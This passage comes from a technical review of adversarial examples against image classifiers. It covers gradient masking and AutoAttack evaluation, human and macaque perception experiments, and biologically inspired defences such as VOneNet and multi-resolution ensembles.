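The constant λ sets how much the similarity counts. The classifier learns to represent an attacked picture much as the diffusion model represents the clean one. It does not need the diffusion model after training, so classifying an image takes no longer than before. Huang and colleagues report higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

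They also tested whether the diffusion features were enough without adversarial training. A linear classifier trained on the frozen features withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network did, but it was much less robust than an adversarially trained one. The features depended less on fine detail than an ordinary network's do, which may explain their partial resistance. Yagoda and colleagues had proposed a defence of this kind in 2025, which added random noise each time the model classified an image. Its robust accuracy dropped substantially when Huang and colleagues used an attack that accounted for the randomness.

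### Large models that read images and text

Models such as GPT-4 were trained on far more varied data than any CIFAR-10 network, but small perturbations can still fool them. Nie and colleagues' 2026 attacks on six commercial models relied on transfer alone, without access to the models' weights. An attacker with the weights should succeed at least as often, so the reported success rates probably understate how vulnerable the models are.

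In an earlier test of GPT-4, Bartoldson and colleagues gave it the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their record network, and it labelled 44.12% of them correctly. Assuming it would also have labelled all the other images correctly, they put its accuracy at 85.31%, higher than their own network's 73.71%. The attack had targeted their network and not GPT-4, so the result measures how well the examples transfer and can't be compared with robust accuracy under a white-box attack.

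### Defences that only hide the gradient

Many defences looked as good as adversarial training when first published but later failed. A common reason is gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner drew attention to the problem in their 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

The toy classifier of cats and dogs can be made to do this. It gave the image (100, 150, 200) a score of 0.2 and the label "cat", and a change of 8 steps per pixel lowered the score to −0.28. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no labels, because only the sign of the score matters. But the original image now has a score of 200, and the probability of "cat" differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷. A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds this difference to zero, so the loss and every entry of its gradient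 become zero. The fast gradient sign method then leaves the image unchanged, and the classifier appears robust, although the image (92, 158, 192) still fools it.

Real cases are less obvious. In k-Winners-Take-All, a defence by Xiao and colleagues, each layer keeps only its strongest activations and sets the others to zero. A slight change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. The defence's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.40% just by restarting one of AutoAttack's four components 30 times. Another team's attack reduced the robust accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%.

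Four other published or publicly posted defences on RobustBench score between 0.00% and 1.35%. Adversarial training has held up far better. Mądry and colleagues originally reported 45.8% for their network, and years of stronger attacks have lowered that figure by less than two percentage points.

### AutoAttack and its warning signs

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to change:

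- Projected gradient descent on the usual loss, with step sizes that adjust automatically.
- The same search on a loss that compares the class scores and does not change when all scores are multiplied by a constant. This defeats the trick in the toy example.
- A search for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's outputs and no gradients.

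An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four of AutoAttack's attacks. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so researchers cannot choose a weak version to test their own defence, even by accident.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the wider advice in Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist: use several kinds of attack, confirm that each has run long enough to stop improving, and design at least one for the defence in question. The last of these, called an adaptive attack, is the hardest to do well. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that new adaptive attacks defeated many defences whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

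Some results suggest that a defence scored well only because the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. An attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat one that does, because it has less information. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. Adversarial examples made on another network should not work better than a direct attack either. One defence on RobustBench, which added a new component to an existing robust network, had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack. When it was also tested on adversarial examples made on the original network, its accuracy fell to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

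Implausibly high accuracy against very large perturbations is another warning sign. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.7 of the full range. That is enough to turn every image a uniform grey, so no classifier could really be that accurate.

Testing with attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certification gives a lower bound by proving, for individual images, that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. For one network on RobustBench, the proofs cover 32.24% of images and 32.64% are still classified correctly under AutoAttack, so the true figure lies between the two. The trade-off is low accuracy on clean images, of which this network classifies only 44.73% correctly. For most networks, the gap between the two bounds is much wider.

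### Why iterative and random defences are hard to rank

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from RobustBench because AutoAttack cannot test them reliably. The first kind has zero gradients almost everywhere, for example because it rounds the input to a few levels. The second uses random noise, and the third runs an optimisation to search for its answer to each image. The last two exclusions matter more for generative defences, many of which do one or the other.

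A randomised classifier can give the same image different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy is unclear. If it labels an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, someone who submits that image 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one error. Randomness also makes each gradient noisy. An attacker can average the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation, but Croce and colleagues caution that this is not always enough. A test that averages over too few runs will make the defence look stronger than it is.

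The remaining restriction covers classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image, such as searching for the generated picture that best matches the input. To find the gradient of the final label, an attacker has to trace the effect of each pixel through the whole search, which may take a great deal of computation or be impractical. Testers usually have to design a special loss for each such defence, and the test result depends on how well they design it.

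A defence excluded by these rules is not necessarily weak. Randomness can improve robustness and even provide certificates, and Croce and colleagues say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears. Until then, a robust accuracy above 73.71% does not by itself show that an iterative or random defence beats adversarial training, because it may have faced a weaker attack. Feedback networks that run a fixed number of rounds without randomness are easier to judge, because an attacker can treat each round as another set of layers and compute the gradient through all of them.

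## How far people are fooled

Nobody can run a white-box attack on a person's brain, so researchers test whether attacks on networks transfer to people. They build images that fool networks, show them to volunteers and record the answers.

### Guessing the machine's label

Even when people are not fooled by an image, they might be able to see why a network was. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told volunteers that a machine had labelled some strange pictures and asked them to guess its answers. Many of the pictures were Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, evolved patterns that AlexNet labels with high confidence. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 of these patterns, each with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another pattern. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. When other volunteers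 had to choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them still did better than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that counting the people who beat chance exaggerates how far people agree with the network. With 48 labels, guessing matches AlexNet on one pattern in 48 on average, so anyone who matched it on just two patterns counted as agreeing with it. By this measure, blindfolded people would show 45% agreement. Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average share of images on which people matched the network.

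| Images | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved static | Eight images for a given label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered corner | Network's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
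| Altered 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

People did better than chance in every row, but often not by much. The altered digits mostly still look like the originals, as adversarial examples should by definition, and people picked the network's wrong digit only slightly more often than they would have by guessing.

How often people agree with the network also depends on the labels they can choose from. The network classifies one pattern, which contains a glowing orange curve, as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. A person choosing between "volcano" and "bagel" can guess the network's label from the colour alone. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and offered three alternatives that shared such a feature, which for this pattern were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where chance is 25%.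 With random alternatives, the figure was 49.8%.

Agreement also depended on the choice of image. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several patterns for each label, and agreement fell below chance when Dujmović and colleagues used the least convincing ones. People can often see a colour or shape that might have prompted the label, but they can seldom identify the label from that alone. Forced choices also don't show how often people are guessing, so *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to its test.

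### Very brief viewing

Guessing a machine's answer is different from being fooled by the picture. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether perturbations change what people report when they see an image only very briefly.

Each perturbation was built to fool ten convolutional networks at once, since an attack that works on many networks is more likely to work on another. A layer in front of each network blurred the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, which stopped the attack from using detail that a viewer could not see. The L∞ budget was 32/255, large enough for people to notice the change.

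Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, interrupt the processing of the picture. They then chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

Any visible disturbance could cause mistakes, so the researchers also showed pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. Flipping the perturbation keeps its strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. On two networks that weren't used to create the perturbations, upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while upside-down ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers. People also made more mistakes with the upright version. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but less so for spiders and snakes.

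In another condition, neither label was correct. A viewer might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the attacker's label more than half the time in all three groups, which a loss of image quality alone would not explain.

The effect was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people. Upright perturbations raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points more than upside-down ones did.

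Elsayed and colleagues judged that people with unlimited time would generally still name the original object. They suggested that feedback and sideways connections in the brain, which need time to act, might protect people, or that people with more time may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that feedforward networks cannot help researchers find.

Extra time does not clearly remove the effect. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, their error rates were 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with upside-down ones. The perturbation budget was 32/255, so some of these errors may have occurred because the perturbation covered parts of the animal.

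### Smaller perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then reduced the budget to between 2/255 and 16/255. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a given class. For example, both might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people would be asked which looked more like a cat. The omelette itself gives no reason to choose either image, so even a slight influence of the perturbation can show up in the answers.

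In three experiments of this kind, each with almost 400 people, participants chose the version that the networks favoured about 53% to 57% of the time, averaged over the perturbation budgets. In the experiment with two competing target classes, they did so 52% of the time at a budget of 2/255. A network that had not been used to build the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time.

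The experiments ruled out several simpler explanations. One experiment compared each perturbation with its mirror image, which has the same strength and texture. In another, people answered different questions about the same pair of pictures, and their choices changed with the question. Someone who just picked the more distorted picture would have chosen the same one each time.

People can therefore use information in these perturbations, but it has very little effect on their decisions. When asked to name a single picture, they made few mistakes even with perturbations of 16/255. People may perceive the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, but so weakly that the visible object almost always outweighs them.

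Part of the effect may come from faint changes to shape. In another experiment, people found perturbations from a network that uses self-attention, as vision transformers do, more convincing than those from a convolutional network. The self-attention network's perturbations contained more edges, often along outlines already in the photograph. The difference in edge strength correlated only weakly with people's choices (0.16), so edges alone explain little of the preference.

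### Perturbations built on robust classifiers

These perturbations came mainly from standard networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that perturbations from robust classifiers affected people far more than those from standard networks.

Gaziv and colleagues used a standard ResNet-50 and three versions that they had adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They ran projected gradient descent on each network to alter photographs from nine broad animal categories, pushing each picture either away from its correct category or towards a chosen one, such as from "dog" to "crab". They then recruited 119 people online, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and picked one of nine category buttons. The researchers corrected for careless answers, whose rate they estimated from trials with simple circles and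 triangles.

Perturbations from the standard network hardly affected people, even at an L2 attack budget of 30. When the perturbations came from the network trained at a budget of 3, people failed to name the original category about 90% of the time at the same attack budget of 30. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. They chose the target category 55% of the time when the starting pictures came from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time when the starting picture was pure noise.

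A plausible explanation, based on Ilyas and colleagues' account, is that an attacker has to alter visible features such as fur, eyes or claws to change a robust network's answer, and people use those features too. The effect on people also depended on the strength of the training. A network trained at a budget of 1 affected people less than one trained at 3, and one trained at 10 disrupted their reports less efficiently than the one trained at 3.

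People were still harder to fool than a robust network. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to produce the same error rate in people as in a second robust ResNet-50. This second network was not used to create the perturbations, so neither it nor the people faced a white-box attack. But it shared the first network's design and training method, which would help the perturbations transfer to it. The factor of two may therefore overstate people's advantage.

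Changing the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. If feedback corrected these perturbations within a few hundred milliseconds, the longer times should have helped. This is only weak evidence against a role for feedback, because the main experiment used no masks, so the brain could keep processing a picture after it disappeared, even at short viewing times. Elsayed and colleagues used masks, but they also built their perturbations on different networks. An experiment would have to vary the two separately to find out which matters.

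### How large a budget of 30 is

On a 224 by 224 image, an L2 budget of 30 allows every pixel value to change by about 20 of its 255 steps, compared with a little over 2 steps for the usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10. A budget of 30 is about five times the largest L2 change possible under the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, and ten times the budget used to train the most effective network. Two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a perturbation of 30 is nearly a quarter of the distance between them.

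With such a large budget, the picture may no longer show the original object. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that an attacker with an L2 budget above 20 can paste in a small target object. If 90% of viewers no longer report a dog, it is hard to argue that "dog" is still the true label. Many of these images may therefore not be adversarial examples, and the 90% figure can't be compared with a classifier's error rate at the usual budgets.

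The size of the change alone does not explain the effect. Blending in a photograph of the target category at the same budget had no effect on people's choices. Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations were larger, equivalent to an L2 size of 48.7 by Guo and colleagues' calculation, yet they caused far fewer mistakes. With the best network, the chance that people chose the target category first passed 10% at a budget of about 9, so some effect also appears well below 30.

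On small images, even attacks that stay within the usual limit on pixel changes can alter what people see. In Bartoldson and colleagues' small test with CIFAR-10 pictures, people identified only about 90% of attacked images correctly, compared with 73.71% for the network that the attacks targeted. The difference is partly because the attacks were designed to fool that network rather than people.

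### Attacking neurons in a monkey's brain

A person's answers show only the end result of visual processing. Guo and colleagues measured an earlier step directly, in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex. This area is the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects, and is roughly comparable to the layer just before a network's class scores.

They recorded 21 sites, each picking up a small group of neurons, and fitted a robust ResNet-50 to predict the responses. They attacked the fitted model, showed the monkey the resulting images, and refitted the model to the new recordings. After repeating this over six days, they measured how far each site's response r could be moved:

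sensitivity = E[ max_(‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε) |r(x + δ) − r(x)| ] / σ

Here E is the average over photographs, and σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to different unaltered photographs. A sensitivity of 1 means that an attack changes the response about as much as switching to a different photograph typically does.

The monkey's neurons were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks. The networks faced white-box attacks, while the monkey faced attacks designed using an imperfect model of its brain, so its neurons are probably more sensitive than the measurements show. As the model improved between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold.

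On average, an L2 budget of about 4 was enough to make a picture from a site's least preferred category excite the site as much as one from its most preferred category. At a budget of 1, people detected the perturbation 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results seem hard to reconcile with how reliably primates recognise objects. Guo and colleagues suggest that recognition may be less robust than it appears, or that a later stage corrects the errors. They attacked one site at a time, and a decision that draws on many neurons could stay the same when one of them responds wrongly.

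Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, showed how selective such attacks can be. They altered photographs to drive chosen combinations of about ten recorded sites in the brains of three macaques, while disturbing the rest as little as possible. Activity moved in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations on average, about two and a half times the unintended change. One site normally fired 54 to 294 times a second in response to photographs, but averaged 514 for the altered ones. The researchers could barely see the alterations, and they suggest that many different patterns of activity may produce the same perception. The recordings show that the neurons were sensitive to these changes, but the study did not test whether the monkeys misidentified the pictures.

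Brain scans of people offer only indirect evidence so far. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) fitted networks to existing functional MRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain, from four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs. They then altered pictures to change the brain responses that the fitted models predicted. With standard networks, tiny changes to a picture greatly altered the predicted response, but the same changes seldom worked on another model. Robust networks needed larger changes, and these made sense to a viewer. For example, making a picture more face-like raised the predicted response of a brain region that responds to faces. Nobody was scanned while looking at the altered pictures, so these predictions remain untested.

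Robust networks may therefore predict well which small changes affect a brain, yet not recognise objects as a brain does. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, tested this with recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects. For each pair of classes, such as cars and boats, they found the direction in the neural activity that best separated the two. An image's position along that direction shows how car-like or boat-like it is to that brain. They did the same for each network and correlated the positions image by image.

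The correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57, but the correlation between monkeys and 43 standard networks averaged only 0.29. Adversarial training did not help. Nine networks trained this way averaged 0.27 with the monkeys and 0.69 with one another, so they clearly resemble each other more than they resemble either monkey. The 0.57 is a rough benchmark because it comes from only two animals.

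### Images that make two classifiers disagree

A behavioural test of the same question uses controversial stimuli, images synthesised so that two models confidently give them different labels. Whatever label a person gives such an image, at least one model's label must differ from it. Ordinary photographs are less useful for this test because good classifiers and people mostly agree on them.

Golan and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, using digits and CIFAR-10 images, and found that generative classifiers predicted people's labels better than purely discriminative ones. When a robust classifier and an ordinary one disagreed, people usually agreed with the robust one. But when two robust classifiers disagreed, the images were often unrecognisable, which made people's answers hard to interpret.

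Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided this problem by searching among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. They adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator until one classifier saw class A and the other saw class B, by minimising

−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

The search used only the classifiers' output probabilities, so gradient masking could not hinder it. Reznik and colleagues tested all six pairs of four robust ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L) with eight classes, such as lion, race car and container ship, and produced 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 images, so ten people judged every image. They had no time limit, and for each image they chose between the two classifiers' labels and rated their confidence.

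Each classifier agreed with people about half the time on images built to expose that classifier, from 48.6% for ViT-B to 51.3% for ResNet-101. People were far more consistent with one another, and a person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on images that all ten people labelled the same way, or when people said they were certain.

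The scores average 50% by design, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers and a person can agree with only one. None of the four classifiers did much better than its rivals. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The real scores show that no classifier had boundaries close enough to people's to clearly outscore the others on these images, but they don't show how often a classifier would disagree with people on images chosen differently.

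Classifiers that weren't used to make the images provide a fairer comparison. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. On average, these models agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. The gap is probably much smaller on ordinary photographs, because two robust classifiers had already disagreed about each of these images.

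Adversarial training allows such disagreements because it constrains a classifier only close to its training photographs. The generated images can lie much further away, where a person still sees a lion or a lorry but the training doesn't determine where the boundary between them should be.

People may also have individual weak spots that a search aimed at one person might find, but such a search would take a great many trials with that person. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) instead collected labels from 246 people for almost 20,000 digit images, made so that networks would be uncertain or disagree about them, to study how people's perceptions vary.

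### Which human advantage survives

People remain much harder to fool than standard classifiers at the usual perturbation limits. In these experiments, perturbations of 4/255 or less never made people misname more than a small share of full-size photographs. The difference is too large for inattentive volunteers or awkward questions to explain. But it depends on the attacks researchers know how to make, all of which come from models that only approximate human vision.

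People's advantage over robust classifiers is smaller and less certain. In the best direct comparison, people withstood perturbations twice as large, but attacks built with a better model of human vision could reduce that difference. Guo and colleagues' attacks became stronger when they refitted their model to the monkey's neurons. They propose a similar experiment with people, using each round of answers to improve the model that builds the next round of images. Until someone runs it, nobody can say whether people would keep any advantage over a robust classifier if both faced equally well-informed attacks.

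There is firmer evidence that people agree with one another about strange pictures on which robust classifiers disagree. People's advantage here is in where they draw the boundaries between classes, and a classifier can score well on RobustBench without it.

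## Differences between eyes, brains and image classifiers

Human vision differs from an image classifier in many ways besides feedback in the visual cortex. People see most sharply at the centre of gaze and keep moving their eyes. Their neurons respond noisily, and they learn from years of handling moving objects instead of from labelled photographs. Researchers have built some of these properties into networks and tested them with adversarial attacks. Part of people's advantage may also come from unequal tests, since no white-box attack on the brain exists.

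### What the missing gradients can explain

Query-based attacks fall between white-box and transferred attacks. The attacker lacks the target's gradients but can try images on the target and adjust them based on its outputs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) separates these from attacks by transfer alone, in which the attacker never queries the target. Almost all the images used to test people relied on transfer alone.

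In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) measured how much an attacker's access to a network matters by attacking robust ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives the share of images whose label changed. The last column shows the best attack that used ordinary networks as surrogates and made no queries to the target.

| Robust target | AutoAttack, with gradients | Square Attack, with queries | Best transfer attack |
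|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 2.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 2.92% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.14% |

A robust network that faced only transferred attacks would therefore look almost immune, much as people do. When Djilani and colleagues switched to a robust surrogate, one method's success rate against Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. Similarly, Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from robust networks affect people far more than perturbations from ordinary networks do.

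By contrast, the best transferred attack at the same budget changed 90.11% of an ordinary ResNet-50's labels. People resist images like these, so missing gradients do not fully explain people's advantage over ordinary classifiers. However, the surrogate closely resembled the target, and attacks transfer less well between networks of different designs. A brain might resist transferred attacks simply because it is unlike any surrogate.

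Recordings from neurons are better evidence, because researchers can fit the surrogate directly to the brain. By the sixth day, Guo and colleagues had about 100,000 samples for fitting their model of a macaque's neurons. Attacks built with this model changed the neurons' responses much more than random noise or blending in another picture did, so experiments without such a model had underestimated the neurons' sensitivity. But the neurons were still about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network. Collecting 100,000 answers from one person, at two seconds each, would take more than 55 hours, and each answer would carry less information than the firing rates of 21 recording sites.

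In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) object that sensitive neurons do not imply fragile perception. Nobody tested what the monkey saw, but they assume that the altered pictures did not fool it, and infer that its brain represents an object's category across many neurons.

Missing gradients could therefore explain most or all of people's apparent advantage over robust classifiers. They probably explain much less of the advantage over ordinary classifiers, since attacks on the neurons would have to become about ten times as effective to eliminate that advantage.

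### Uneven sampling and eye movements

Light-sensitive cones are densest at the centre of the retina and thin out towards its edges. People therefore see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, and move their eyes to inspect the rest. A standard classifier samples the whole image evenly. Uneven sampling might make a network rely on larger shapes, which a small perturbation cannot easily change.

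Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two versions of this idea:

- **Retinal fixations:** the computer resamples the image densely around one point and sparsely elsewhere, then passes it to a ResNet.
- **Cortical fixations:** it cuts out squares 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide around one point, shrinks them all to 40 by 40, and processes each in a separate branch. This imitates neurons that respond to areas of different sizes.

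During training, the fixation point was random. During testing, each network averaged its class scores over five fixed points.

Both networks beat the best comparison network by up to about 30 percentage points at budgets up to 0.02, or roughly 5/255, but the benefit disappeared at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was close to zero at about 13/255, and both networks were less robust than an adversarially trained one. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was higher with retinal sampling (62.90%) and lower with cortical sampling (56.32%) than for the standard network (59.46%).

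When Reddy and colleagues replaced the uneven sampling with uniform shrinking and enlarging, robustness fell below that of the best comparison network, so blur and repeated views alone do not explain the gain. They also checked for gradient masking and found no sign that it explained the gains at small perturbation budgets. Gradient attacks worked better than transferred ones, multi-step attacks worked at least as well as single-step ones, and a large enough budget reduced accuracy to zero. However, most attacks took only five steps, and the tests predate the routine use of AutoAttack.

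Eye movements may not explain much of people's resistance to adversarial examples. In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, viewers saw each picture too briefly to shift their gaze, yet the perturbations only modestly increased their errors.

Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, found a less direct link between robust networks and peripheral vision. They used an adversarially trained network to synthesise images that it represented in nearly the same way as the originals. People could not tell these images from the originals when they appeared slightly more than 30 degrees from the centre of gaze. Their ability to do so changed with distance from the centre much as it did for images made with classical models of peripheral vision. Robust networks and peripheral vision may therefore discard similar details, but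 the experiment did not test whether discarding them protects people from attacks.

### A fixed early stage with noisy neurons

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1. Networks that predicted the neurons' responses better were also more robust to very small perturbations, with a correlation of 0.85.

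They then built VOneNet, which replaces a network's first block with a simulation of V1. Its filters respond to stripes of particular widths and orientations, in proportions measured in real neurons, and stay fixed during training. The simulation adds random noise to each unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activity. They set the average response to 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, so the noise has a typical size of √0.324 ≈ 0.57 spikes, which is larger than the response. Later layers have to learn patterns that remain detectable despite this noise.

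The table compares versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The attacks used L∞ budgets between 1/1020 and 1/255, and similarly small budgets under two other measures.

| Network | Clean images | Attacked images | Images with noise, blur or other common damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| With simulated V1 | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
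| With simulated V1 but no noise | 74.3% | 20.5% | 41.5% |

Without noise, the V1 filters raised accuracy under attack by only about 4 points. Adding noise alone to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's total improvement across attacks and common damage. The noisy and noise-free versions predicted real V1 responses about equally well, so resemblance to V1 does not by itself determine robustness.

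Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step to keep the noise from weakening their attacks. When they switched the noise off after training, which gave the attacker an exact gradient, more than half of the gain remained. The noise had therefore changed what the later layers learned.

This is good evidence of a real gain, but only against tiny perturbations. The largest L∞ budget was a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, and accuracy fell to zero as budgets grew. The linear account suggests why noise gives only limited protection. The simulated V1 has about 1.6 million units. If a later unit summed their outputs with equal weight, shifting each by 0.001 spikes in the same direction would change the sum by about 1,600, while independent noise would typically change it by about 720.

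### Many resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) extends the idea of multiple views by giving a network each CIFAR image at four resolutions, from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4 pixels, all enlarged to the same size and stacked together. Each copy also gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour. These changes imitate the blur and jitter from eye movements.

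The defence also predicts a label from each of several layers of the network. An attack that makes the last layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers still classifying it as a dog. Averaging the layers' scores would let one badly fooled layer dominate, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan devised a rule called CrossMax to combine them.

Suppose two layers give "dog" 2 and "car" 1, while a fooled layer gives "dog" 0 and "car" 10. The averages are 1.33 and 4, so "car" wins. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which leaves (0, −1), (0, −1) and (−10, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which is zero for both classes here. Taking the middle remaining score for each class gives 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so "dog" wins. (For layers of one network, the rule may use another rank, such as the third highest.)

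Without adversarial training, the defence reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 result would have beaten the leading adversarially trained network. With light adversarial training, robust accuracy rose to about 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100. Images optimised to fool the network also looked like the target class, which seemed to show that the network's gradients were useful and that it relied on features people recognise.

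A stronger evaluation removed most of the gain. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code, without adversarial training, and attacked 100 test images from each collection. Each row from the fourth onwards adds to the attack in the row above.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
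|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Building the images on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this attack with a second one lowered the figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. CrossMax had masked the gradients. In the example above, slightly changing the fooled layer's "dog" score has no effect on the output, so the gradient carries no information about that score. A copy that averages the layers gives the attacker a smoother gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging over many random draws was crucial and that the benefit levelled off at about 100. Dapello and colleagues used a tenth as many per step, so VOneNet's accuracy with its noise switched on may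 also be somewhat too high.

An earlier version of the evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero, but it mistakenly measured each attack round's budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that twenty rounds could change a pixel by up to 160/255. The table comes from the corrected version. Fort's own preliminary test of a stronger form of the defence gave more than 20% on CIFAR-100, still far below the original 48%.

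Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the network. At a lecture, most of the audience chose the same labels as the network, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, but the test used only two pictures and a short list of possible answers. In Bartoldson and colleagues' test with CIFAR-10, people still identified about 90% of attacked images correctly, so changes in what people see are unlikely to explain a fall in accuracy to 11%.

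### Learning from a changing world

Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspect that people resist attacks partly because they recognise objects from a stream of changing views, while a classifier learns to label still pictures. A child who turns a toy in their hands sees its apparent shape, size and shading change while the object stays the same. A faint pattern of pixels would rarely persist through those changes, so it would be a poor cue to learn. By handling the toy, the child also sees which parts move together.

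The idea is plausible, but the multi-resolution defence tests only a small part of it, because altered copies of one photograph do not show an object from new angles. Changing views also do not protect a network trained on still images, since the stop-sign stickers described earlier fooled a classifier in most frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

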